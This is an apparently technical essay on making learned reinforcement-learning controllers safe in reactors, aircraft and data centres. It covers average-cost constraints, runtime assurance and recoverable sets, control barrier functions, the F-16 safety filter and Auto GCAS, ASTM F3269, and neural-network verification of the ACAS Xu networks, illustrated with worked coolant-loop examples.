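$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, and $d$ is the cost limit. A common method multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the average is below $d$. Engineers then only have to choose $d$, which is easier to connect to a safety plan than a penalty chosen by trial and error.

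However, the limit applies to an average. Let $d$ be 0.1, and suppose a policy keeps the coolant within its temperature limit in 99 runs out of 100 but leaves it too hot for ten minutes in the remaining run. Its average cost is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.1,$$

so the policy meets the constraint. A policy that overheats the coolant for six seconds in every run has the same average. The fuel might easily tolerate six seconds but not ten minutes, and the constraint cannot tell the two policies apart. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses a similar temperature limit and reaches the same conclusion: the guarantee is statistical and does not prohibit individual violations.

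*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. Four of them, simplified here, lead to different conclusions about whether the policy that allows ten minutes of overheating in one run out of 100 is safe.

| What the constraint limits | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | Average no greater than 0.1 | Accepted |
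| Probability of any violation in a run | No more than 1 run in 1,000 | Rejected, because 1 run in 100 has a violation |
| Total cost in every run | Never more than 0.1 | Rejected, because one run costs 10 |
| Cost at every step | No step above the temperature limit | Rejected |

The stricter forms are closer to what a safety case needs but harder to work with. Wachi and colleagues describe the limit on probability as quite challenging to solve directly, so researchers usually approximate it. One approximation limits the average number of violations per run. The probability of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed this average, so limiting the average to one in 100,000 would also keep that probability at or below one in 100,000.

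The choice of cost therefore matters as much as the choice of $d$. The vehicle's collision requirement fits the constrained formulation exactly if a collision that ends the mission has a cost of 1 and $d = 0.1$. Its exposure requirement does not fit if every step in an unsafe zone has a cost of 1, but it would fit if a mission had a cost of 1 when it exceeded 20 such steps and 0 otherwise. Engineers would still have to decide how many missions may exceed the 20-step limit.

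A limit on the total cost of a run also doesn't directly set a limit for the next action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to get a limit for each action. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per action. If the controller has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit drops to 2/50, or 0.04. Combined with stricter margins in heavy traffic, this reduced collisions in simulated driving from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The guarantee assumes that an acceptable alternative action always exists, and it covers the estimated cost of being too close to other vehicles, not collisions themselves.

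### An argument for a cooling-pump controller

In a hypothetical plant, a learned policy sets the speed of the main coolant pumps while the reactor produces power. The policy no longer learns. A conventional limiter keeps the pumps between 80 and 100 per cent of full speed and restricts how quickly their speed can change. The protection system is separate, and the controller may again cause one shutdown every 20 years.

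The top claim is that the policy's speed commands are acceptably safe while the reactor produces power. Five claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps stay within the limiter's range whatever the policy requests | Tests and failure analysis of the limiter | The limiter shares no parts with the learned controller |
| No sequence of speeds within that range can damage the fuel before the protection system acts | Thermal analysis of the worst sequence | Each pump speed still delivers the flow used in the analysis |
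| The policy causes a shutdown no more than once in 20 years | Long simulated operation, then supervised trials at the plant | The simulator reproduces the situations that the policy will bring about |
| The policy cannot use up protections needed in an accident | Wiring checks showing that it commands only these pumps, and a wear counter that can hand control to a conventional controller | The counter measures the kind of wear that matters |
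| A shutdown disconnects the policy from the pumps | Tests of the disconnecting signal | The signal still works if the plant loses power |

Under this argument, a request for 87 per cent speed is justified in advance because the thermal analysis covers the whole range of speeds and the most harmful sequence of them that the limiter allows. This also answers the objection about sequences, because engineers don't have to predict which ones the policy will choose.

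Only the claim about shutdowns depends on what the policy has learned. Adelard's random number generator could satisfy the other four claims. A limit on the average is also the right kind for the shutdown claim, so the developers could train the policy with a limit of 0.05 shutdowns per simulated year on average.

The weakest assumption is that the simulator reproduces the situations the policy will bring about. Suppose noise in the real flow sensors makes the pump speed hunt, which never happened in simulation, and this causes one shutdown a year. Other faults cause one every 20 years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. The yearly chance that a dangerous fault meets a failed protection system is then

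$$(1 + 0.05) \times 10^{-4} = 1.05 \times 10^{-4},$$

about ten times the plant's target of $10^{-5}$, even though every speed the policy requested was within the approved range. Operators would notice the repeated shutdowns, but by then the plant would already have been running above its target.

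## Checking each action before it is carried out

The limiter on the hypothetical coolant pumps allows the same range of speeds at every temperature, so engineers have to choose a range that is safe in the worst conditions the plant may face. Runtime assurance tests each command against the current state before it reaches the pump, so the check can be less strict. Slow pumping, for example, may be harmless when the coolant is 20 °C below its limit but dangerous when it is 5 °C below.

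Checking each action also links the justification of a single command to that of a whole class of commands. If the safety case shows that every command that passes the check is acceptable, engineers have justified each of those commands in advance. They then have to prove properties of the check and the backup controller rather than of the policy.

### From a proposed command to an applied one

At each control step, a typical arrangement works like this:

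1. The policy reads the state and proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict where the command could lead.
3. If every predicted result is acceptable, the command goes to the machine unchanged.
4. If some result is unacceptable, the software changes the command or rejects it.
5. If no acceptable command remains, a backup controller takes over.

Researchers use different names for versions of this arrangement, and *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes three. An *action mask* removes forbidden options from a list before the policy chooses. It cannot forbid anything its designers left out, and it doesn't directly handle continuous commands such as a pump speed. A *filter* changes a command by the smallest amount that makes it acceptable. *Runtime assurance*, in the narrow sense, switches to the backup controller when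 a command fails its test. *Shielding* is a looser term, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) uses for checks that engineers compute in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model.

Every version of this check needs a safe action to fall back on when it rejects the proposed one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an alarm needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that blocking a command is different from stopping safely. If a monitor blocks a drone's command to fly forward, for example, the drone keeps its current speed.

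A car stopped at a junction is an easier case because it can wait. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) used traffic predictions to mask dangerous moves. The car could wait or pull out at one of three accelerations, and it waited if every acceleration risked a collision. The learned policies had no collisions in simulation, but the safety guarantee assumes that other drivers behave roughly as predicted and do not try to cause a crash. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so it needs a backup controller that can fly it.

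### The recoverable set

A backup controller takes time to act, and the machine keeps changing in the meantime. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its limits. The monitor allows a command only if every possible next state lies in that set:

$$F(x,u,w) \in R \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the proposed command and $R$ is the recoverable set. The set $W$ contains all the disturbances the engineers have allowed for, such as gusts of wind, and $w$ is any one of them. The model $F$ gives the next state.

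Suppose the coolant in a loop must never exceed 320 °C. Reduced pumping saves electricity but warms the coolant by 2 °C a step. The backup controller restores full pumping, but it takes three steps to have any effect, and the coolant gains another 6 °C while it does. The recoverable set therefore ends at 314 °C. One more step of reduced pumping must not take the coolant past that point, so

$$T + 2 + (3 \times 2) \le 320, \quad \text{so} \quad T \le 312.$$

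A cruder check that compared only the next temperature with the limit would allow reduced pumping at 318 °C. One step later, the coolant would be at 320 °C, and the backup could not stop it from reaching 326 °C.

If the thermometer can be wrong by 1 °C, a reading of 312 °C might mean the true temperature is 313 °C. The monitor must therefore block reduced pumping once the reading passes 311 °C.

Now suppose deposits build up in the heat exchanger (fouling) and reduced pumping warms the coolant by 3 °C per step, but the monitor still uses 2 °C.

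| | Reading | True temperature | After the approved step | When the backup takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exchanger | 311 °C | 312 °C | 314 °C | 320 °C |
| Fouled exchanger | 311 °C | 312 °C | 315 °C | 324 °C |

In the second row, the monitor's arithmetic is correct, but the coolant still exceeds its limit by 4 °C because the check relies on an inaccurate model.

One remedy is to assume the worse rate from the start. With 3 °C a step and the same thermometer, the highest acceptable reading falls to

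$$320 - (4 \times 3) - 1 = 307\ \text{°C}.$$

While the exchanger is clean, this needlessly forbids reduced pumping between 307 and 311 °C. If the plant normally runs in that range, most of the savings that justified using a learned controller are lost.

The monitor could instead estimate the warming rate from recent readings, but it would need five steps of reduced pumping to reliably tell a clean loop from a fouled one. Over five steps, a clean loop warms by 10 °C and a fouled one by 15 °C. With an error of up to 1 °C at each end, the readings would show a rise of 8 to 12 °C in the clean loop and 13 to 17 °C in the fouled one. Over any shorter period, the two ranges touch or overlap. But a fouled loop at a true 312 °C passes its limit in only three steps. Deposits usually build up slowly, so the monitor should have many earlier readings from cooler conditions to provide a warning, but it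 would have no such warning of a sudden blockage.

A third approach builds the set from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one group of runs to propose a larger set of allowed states and a separate group to certify it, and adopts the larger set only if it passes. This avoids certifying the set with the same data that suggested it, but both groups come from the system as it was during the runs. The method applies its filter only inside the certified set, and ends or resets the run if the state leaves it. A simulator can be reset, but a real cooling loop would need a backup that also works outside the set.

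### Adding the reserve to the check

The same check can protect the emergency tank that the invented controller drained. The tank held 300 tonnes of water, the safety plan reserved 240, and each valve opening used two tonnes. Suppose the loop with the 320 °C limit draws on that tank. The state must now include both the temperature $T$ and the amount of water in the tank, $M$.

The backup's own needs also count. If it opens the valve twice while it restores full pumping, it uses 4 tonnes, so the controller must leave 244 tonnes rather than 240. The recoverable set becomes

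$$R = \{(T, M) : T \le 314 \text{ and } M \ge 244\}.$$

After $k$ openings the tank holds $300 - 2k$ tonnes, so the controller may open the valve up to 28 times. The earlier calculation gave a limit of 30 because it did not include the water that the backup might use.

When the monitor checks two conditions, it can run out of acceptable commands. On a hot afternoon, the coolant might be near 314 °C with 244 tonnes in the tank. Reducing the pumping would make the loop too hot, and opening the valve would use the reserve. If one pump at full speed cannot hold the temperature, the plan has to include another action, such as starting the second pump and paying for the electricity.

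The limit on water use must also be lifted when the reserve is needed. The plan reserves 240 tonnes in case the pumps fail, and a monitor that went on enforcing the limit after a failure would keep water from a core that needed it. The check must therefore include whether the pumps are working, and someone has to decide in advance when to release the reserve. Similarly, an aircraft's monitor should stop an ordinary flight from burning the fuel reserve, but release it when the aircraft has to divert.

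### Choosing the nearest acceptable command

Rejecting a command outright can be wasteful if a slightly different one would do. A filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the policy's proposal:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{RL}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety condition.}$$

Here $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy's proposal, $U$ is the set of commands the equipment can carry out, $u^*$ is the command that reaches the machine, and $\lVert u - u_{\text{RL}} \rVert$ is the distance between a command $u$ and the proposal. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the correcting layer in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* solves a problem of this kind.

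The safety condition often comes from a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ that is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. For a machine whose state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The term $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero, and $g(x)$ is the effect of the command on that rate. The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ gives how much $h$ changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which $h$ changes over time. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. Almost any command satisfies the condition well inside the set, where $h$ is large, but at the edge $h$ is zero and must not decrease.

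For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

In the cooling loop, let $h = 314 - T$, and ignore sensor error. Suppose the pump speed $u$ can now take any value up to 100 per cent, and the coolant warms by $0.2 \times (90 - u)$ °C a step. A speed of 80 per cent gives the familiar 2 °C, and 90 per cent holds the temperature steady. With $\gamma = 0.2$ the condition becomes

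$$0.2\,(90 - u) \le 0.2\,(314 - T), \quad \text{so} \quad u \ge T - 224.$$

If the policy always proposes 80 per cent, the filter does not change the command up to 304 °C. It raises the speed to 85 per cent at 309 °C and 90 per cent at 314 °C. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition reduces to the earlier rule that the next state must lie in the recoverable set, and the filter would not change the command until the coolant passed 312 °C. The smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter act earlier, so the loop approaches the edge of that set gradually.

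The filter also handles fouling better in this example. Suppose the pump now has to run at 95 per cent to hold the temperature steady, so that a speed of 80 per cent again warms the coolant by 3 °C a step. The filter doesn't account for this change, but it keeps raising the speed as the coolant warms, and the loop settles at 319 °C. That is 5 °C outside the set the filter was supposed to keep it in, but still below the limit. A thermometer that read 1 °C low would use up the remaining margin.

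*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* lists what the guarantee requires. The machine must start in the safe set, some command that satisfies the barrier condition must always be available, and the functions must meet certain mathematical conditions. The second requirement is often the hardest to meet, because pumps and control surfaces have limits. An engineer can write a barrier function for any temperature, but the barrier condition is useless if it requires running a pump at 130 per cent of its maximum speed.

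### A fighter pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a filter based on these ideas on a modified F-16. It handles the problem of equipment limits by building its safe set from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can carry out, here a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times during the flight, the software simulates what would happen if that turn began now, and calculates

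$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{ h_b\big(\varphi_b(\tau, x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le \tau} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta, x)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the turn, and $\tau$ is how far ahead the software predicts. The function $h$ is negative if the aircraft breaks a limit, and $h_b$ is negative if it has not completed the turn. When $h_I$ is zero or more, the aircraft could therefore start the turn now, stay within every limit and finish in a condition it can maintain. This check does not require mapping the whole recoverable set beforehand. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that rely on a backup manoeuvre in this way.

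The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\, u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\, h_I\}}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ determines how close the aircraft must be to the edge before the backup has much effect. At the edge, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. Further inside, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot hardly notices the filter.

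The team tested it at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024, over five flights and 14 test points. The pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet, below 18,700 feet and across an invisible boundary. The aircraft stayed within these limits every time. In one test, the pilot kept trying for ten minutes.

The acceleration limits held less exactly. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g. The model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues propose a wider margin or a better model of the response.

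The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the oscillation, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. The filter also began to act relatively far above the floor, which reduced the airspace the pilot could use.

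The most revealing problem is that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, which Singletary and colleagues mention only as a subject for future work. The filter did not control airspeed, and the model left out the equation for how it changes. The aircraft could therefore meet the altitude and boundary conditions while losing the speed it needed to stay in the air, much as the coolant stayed within its limits while the tank drained.

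A human flew the aircraft in these tests, not a learned policy. The results are still relevant to learned policies because the filter uses no information about how the pilot chooses commands. A pilot who is trying to break the limits is probably a harder test than a policy that has learned to avoid them. But a policy would fly for thousands of hours and encounter weather and faults that the five test flights did not include.

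### Ground-collision avoidance and shared faults

The best operating record for this kind of check also comes from the F-16. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet, and the system recovered it with less than four seconds to spare.

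According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. Before that, the Air Force flew 103 test flights, and Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked non-interference above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever a hill came near would ruin their missions and tempt them to override it. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment to act, which was possible because an F-16 climbs hard and predictably. A cooling system that responds over several minutes would have to act much earlier.

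Auto GCAS also depends on electrical power and accurate data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in South Korea in May 2023. In less than 30 seconds, the failures spread to the navigation system, the horizon lines on the pilot's display and Auto GCAS. The pilot was in cloud, and the main and standby instruments gave conflicting readings of the aircraft's attitude. He ejected at 710 feet, and the aircraft crashed. Investigators did not find the cause of the power loss.

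The pilot and the system that should have caught his mistakes had failed together. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a similar warning about learned controllers: if a filter uses the same corrupted camera images as the controller, both can go wrong at once. Suppose a policy sends a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through at a rate of

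$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

A shared power supply that fails in a dangerous way once in 100,000 hours adds $10^{-5}$ per hour, a hundred times as much. Improving the policy or the monitor's predictions would then hardly change the total. Separate sensors, computers and power supplies would reduce it, but they add weight, cost and maintenance. The backup controller needs the same protection. A monitor with its own power supply could have detected that the F-16's data were unreliable, but no backup controller could have flown the aircraft level without knowing which way was up.

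### Working out the allowed actions in advance

A monitor that simulates a backup manoeuvre needs a fast computer and a model it can run in flight. Engineers can instead work out the allowed actions before the flight and store them in a table. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) did this for a simulated vehicle that cruises at an altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 metres a second. At that speed, a small change in the angle of attack can produce destructive forces or heat.

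The state consists of altitude, speed, the angle of climb or descent, and mass. Rastgoftar divided these into about 10,000 cells and gave the controller 20 actions, from five angles of attack and four throttle settings. A computer then built the table:

1. From a representative state in each cell, it simulates one step of every action.
2. It removes any action that breaks a limit on air pressure, load, heating or Mach number.
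3. It removes any cell that has no actions left, and then any action that leads into a removed cell.
4. It repeats the removals until nothing changes.

The repetition finds dead ends that checking only one step ahead would miss. The agent chose only from the remaining actions during and after training.

Rastgoftar also had to prevent *chattering*, in which the controller jumps back and forth between distant settings. The agent first searched the allowed actions near the previous one on the grid, and its reward penalized large changes. In the run Rastgoftar plotted, the vehicle started on too steep a flight path, returned to the intended range and settled near its cruising conditions without breaking a limit.

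The simulation demonstrates the method clearly, but it is weak evidence about a real vehicle. It used the same equations as the table, so it could not reveal errors in the model. Rastgoftar leaves the handling of uncertainty to future work.

Checking only one state in each cell can miss an unsafe action even when the equations are right. Suppose engineers made a similar table for the cooling loop, and one cell covered true temperatures from 311 to 313 °C. Reduced pumping passes the check at 312 °C, but if the coolant is really at 313 °C, the same action can end at 321 °C. Engineers could check the least favourable state in each cell, or make the cells smaller. With four variables, halving the cell width in every variable multiplies the number of cells by 16, for example from 10,000 to 160,000.

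The vehicle's table also has no limit that protects a fuel reserve, which any wider flight plan would need. The state already contains the information for such a limit, because mass falls as the vehicle burns fuel. Adding the limit would be easy once someone noticed the need for it.

### When to stop trusting the controller

A monitor that takes over too readily can make a system useless, and sometimes less safe. Each takeover may end a flight or shut down a reactor. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trade-off for a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. Its backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the drone could not resume its flight. They set the simulated wind so that the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights without intervention.

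A drone flying along the edge of its permitted box in still air is in less danger than one further inside with a strong wind behind it, so the parachute should not simply open at a fixed distance from the edge. Lazarus and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the switch that opens the parachute, rather than the autopilot. The switch received a reward of −1 if the drone left the box and $-\alpha$ for opening the parachute. Its inputs were the distance to the edge, the drone's velocity, the wind, and whether the parachute was already open.

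At first the switch opened the parachute on every flight. Random exploration kept triggering the parachute, so the agent had few successful missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with flights controlled by the distance rule. The trained switch then consistently made fewer needless deployments than that rule for the same level of safety.

Learning the switch puts a learned component in the part of the system that engineers most need to trust. Lazarus and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum of nine quantities instead of a neural network, so a reviewer can read every weight and see what it does. This still doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays in the box, because the reward penalizes leaving but doesn't rule it out. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and this is the last moment at which the parachute would help, the best-scoring switch doesn't deploy it when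 the chance of leaving is below 20 per cent, whereas the rule based on the recoverable set would deploy it if there were any chance of leaving.

The simulation also made a favorable assumption about the backup parachute, which slowed the drone's fall but had no direct effect on its sideways motion. Wind could push a real parachute sideways and carry the drone across the boundary that the parachute was meant to protect.

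Needless switching is harder to avoid when the monitor checks often. The controller in the earlier plant was allowed to cause one shutdown in 20 years. A monitor that checks a command every ten seconds makes about 63 million checks in that time. If every takeover shut down the reactor, only one of those checks could be a false alarm. Designers can make this limit easier to meet by choosing a backup that keeps the plant running, such as a conventional controller, and by requiring several failed checks in a row before switching, where the delay is safe. In the cooling loop, each extra step spent waiting at reduced pumping would lower the highest acceptable temperature by another 2 °C.

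Caution can also affect what the policy learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* notes that an agent behind a strict shield never experiences some states and may become too conservative. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) addresses this by starting the agent with a small range of actions that it can expect to be safe, then widening the range as it learns how the system responds. The paper compares this to a trainee helicopter pilot who first lifts off briefly, then lands. An aircraft or reactor controller would normally learn in a simulator, so the range it develops there could be too wide for the real machine.

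### Data-centre cooling

Google has used checks like these in cooling its data centres. In August 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling in several of them. An earlier version had only recommended settings to the operators. Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits.

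The choice then went to the data centre's own control system, which checked it against the operators' preset limits before carrying it out. The AI system also discarded settings if its predictions were too uncertain. Operators could take back control at any time, and the cooling then returned to its ordinary rules. Google and DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

DeepMind later worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment, on a reinforcement learning controller for commercial buildings. In 2022 they reported energy savings in live trials at two sites. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a shield for air conditioning in computer rooms, placed directly after the policy, that predicts the effect of each action and corrects the unsafe ones.

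These systems show that a learned controller can be useful when an independent check screens its actions. They are weaker evidence about nuclear cooling, because a data centre that rejects a good setting and uses its backup only spends a little more on electricity for five minutes. The energy savings also don't show how often the check had to prevent a dangerous setting, or whether it would have caught a rare one.

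### A standard for aircraft

Aviation has a published standard for runtime assurance, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. Its architecture has an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If something is wrong, the system disengages the complex function and starts the recovery function. The standard's worked examples include ground-collision avoidance and an autopilot based on machine learning.

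The learned controller can then lack the development records that DO-178C requires, but the trusted parts still need them. The safety assessment sets the assurance level for those parts, so a monitor that must stop a learned controller from causing a catastrophe would need very rigorous development. This moves the work to software that engineers know how to specify and test, but the safety assessment can still be wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX. That is a particular concern because the standard also allows a person to serve as the recovery function.

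ASTM developed the practice for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit some aspects of crewed ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes people from the FAA and Boeing, describe the reasoning behind its revision. An applicant still has to turn the practice into requirements for a particular aircraft and show that the aircraft meets them.

A similar argument is appearing in the nuclear industry. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) discusses a learned controller that kept the level in a chemical plant's tank steady where a conventional controller would not work. For nuclear plants, Bye suggests limiting such a controller's inputs and outputs, testing it within those limits, and relying on separate safety systems if it fails.

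Bye does not say how to establish that a system is confined, or whether it might share unforeseen causes of failure. The controller that drained the emergency tank could have seemed confined because it had few commands, all of them small.

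## Verifying a learned policy before it is used

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a learned policy before anyone uses it. A successful proof justifies a whole class of the policy's actions in advance. This is useful even with runtime assurance, which does not require engineers to examine the policy, because a policy that often proposes bad commands will often trigger its backup, and in some emergencies no good backup exists.

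### Every input in a region

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network $N$, a region of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to establish that

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which the policy's output lies outside $Y$. The search can find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

Testers also look for counterexamples, but if they find none, they still know little about the inputs they did not test. If a policy misbehaves on one billionth of its input region, a test of 1.5 million random inputs has about a 0.15 per cent chance of hitting the fault.

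Sampling can look convincing without proving that a property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an entrant called SobolBox that samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and usually declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these positive verdicts high-confidence but unsound. The organisers penalised none of SobolBox's 157 answers on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but they penalised two of its 21 answers on a set of image-generating networks.

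### Two neurons by hand

An invented policy sets the speed of a coolant pump from a single reading, $x$, the number of degrees by which the coolant exceeds 300 °C. It has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output $u$ is the pump speed in per cent:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 2), \qquad u = 80 + 5h_1 - 5h_2.$$

Engineers want to prove that the policy never requests less than 75 per cent between 299 and 304 °C.

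An exact search relies on each neuron being either off, with an output of zero, or on. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the policy becomes a linear formula.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Temperatures | Pump speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 299 to 300 °C | 80 |
| On | Off | 300 to 302 °C | $80 + 5x$, rising from 80 to 90 |
| On | On | 302 to 304 °C | 90 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

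The lowest speed in the table is 80 per cent, so the property holds. But each extra neuron can double the number of rows, so a network with 300 neurons could have about $10^{90}$ rows. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case. Practical tools depend on discarding most rows early, like the impossible row in this table.

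The alternative is to calculate bounds that may overestimate the range of outputs but never leave out a possible one. Over these temperatures $h_1$ lies between 0 and 4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, so

$$u \ge 80 + (5 \times 0) - (5 \times 2) = 70.$$

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires 300 °C or less, with $h_2 = 2$, which requires 304 °C. Splitting the range at 302 °C and bounding each part separately raises the bound to 80.

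Sloping bounds can avoid the split. Over the whole range, $h_1$ is at least $0.4x$ and $h_2$ is at most $0.4(x+1)$. Then

$$u \ge 80 + 5(0.4x) - 5(0.4)(x+1) = 78,$$

which proves the property in one calculation. Verifiers can choose slopes such as 0.4 automatically. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools calculate sloping bounds of this kind on graphics processors and split the problem only when the bounds are inconclusive.

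### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of encounters and used it to calculate the best advisory for each situation, rather than finding it by trial and error. The resulting table takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be more memory than certified aircraft computers have, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under three megabytes.

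Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees a second. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers.

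Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of an early prototype. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and considers the on and off cases separately only after repeated repairs fail. Five of the properties show how varied the results were.

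| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A distant and much slower aircraft | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | An aircraft straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
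| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left | Counterexample |

The counterexample to property 8, which took 11 hours to find, confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network. The networks also violated property 2, because they strongly favour repeating their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary.

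A network could satisfy Property 3 and still give its first warning far too late to prevent a collision, because the property covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet a second. At the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The property also allows a turn in either direction.

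### What verifiers can settle now

The 2017 running times are out of date. Reluplex needed about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 for 41 networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Developers who retrain one of these networks can therefore recheck the whole set within six hours.

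More teams are also building verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second overall and was one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu question.

How hard a policy is to verify still depends on its size and type of input. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, but only 38 of 60 about image classifiers that the organisers had included because they were hard to verify. A policy that takes only a few temperatures or speeds as input is relatively easy to verify. The invented trim policy, with 4,737 adjustable numbers, is smaller than a single ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. A policy that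 steers a drone directly from camera images would be much harder to verify.

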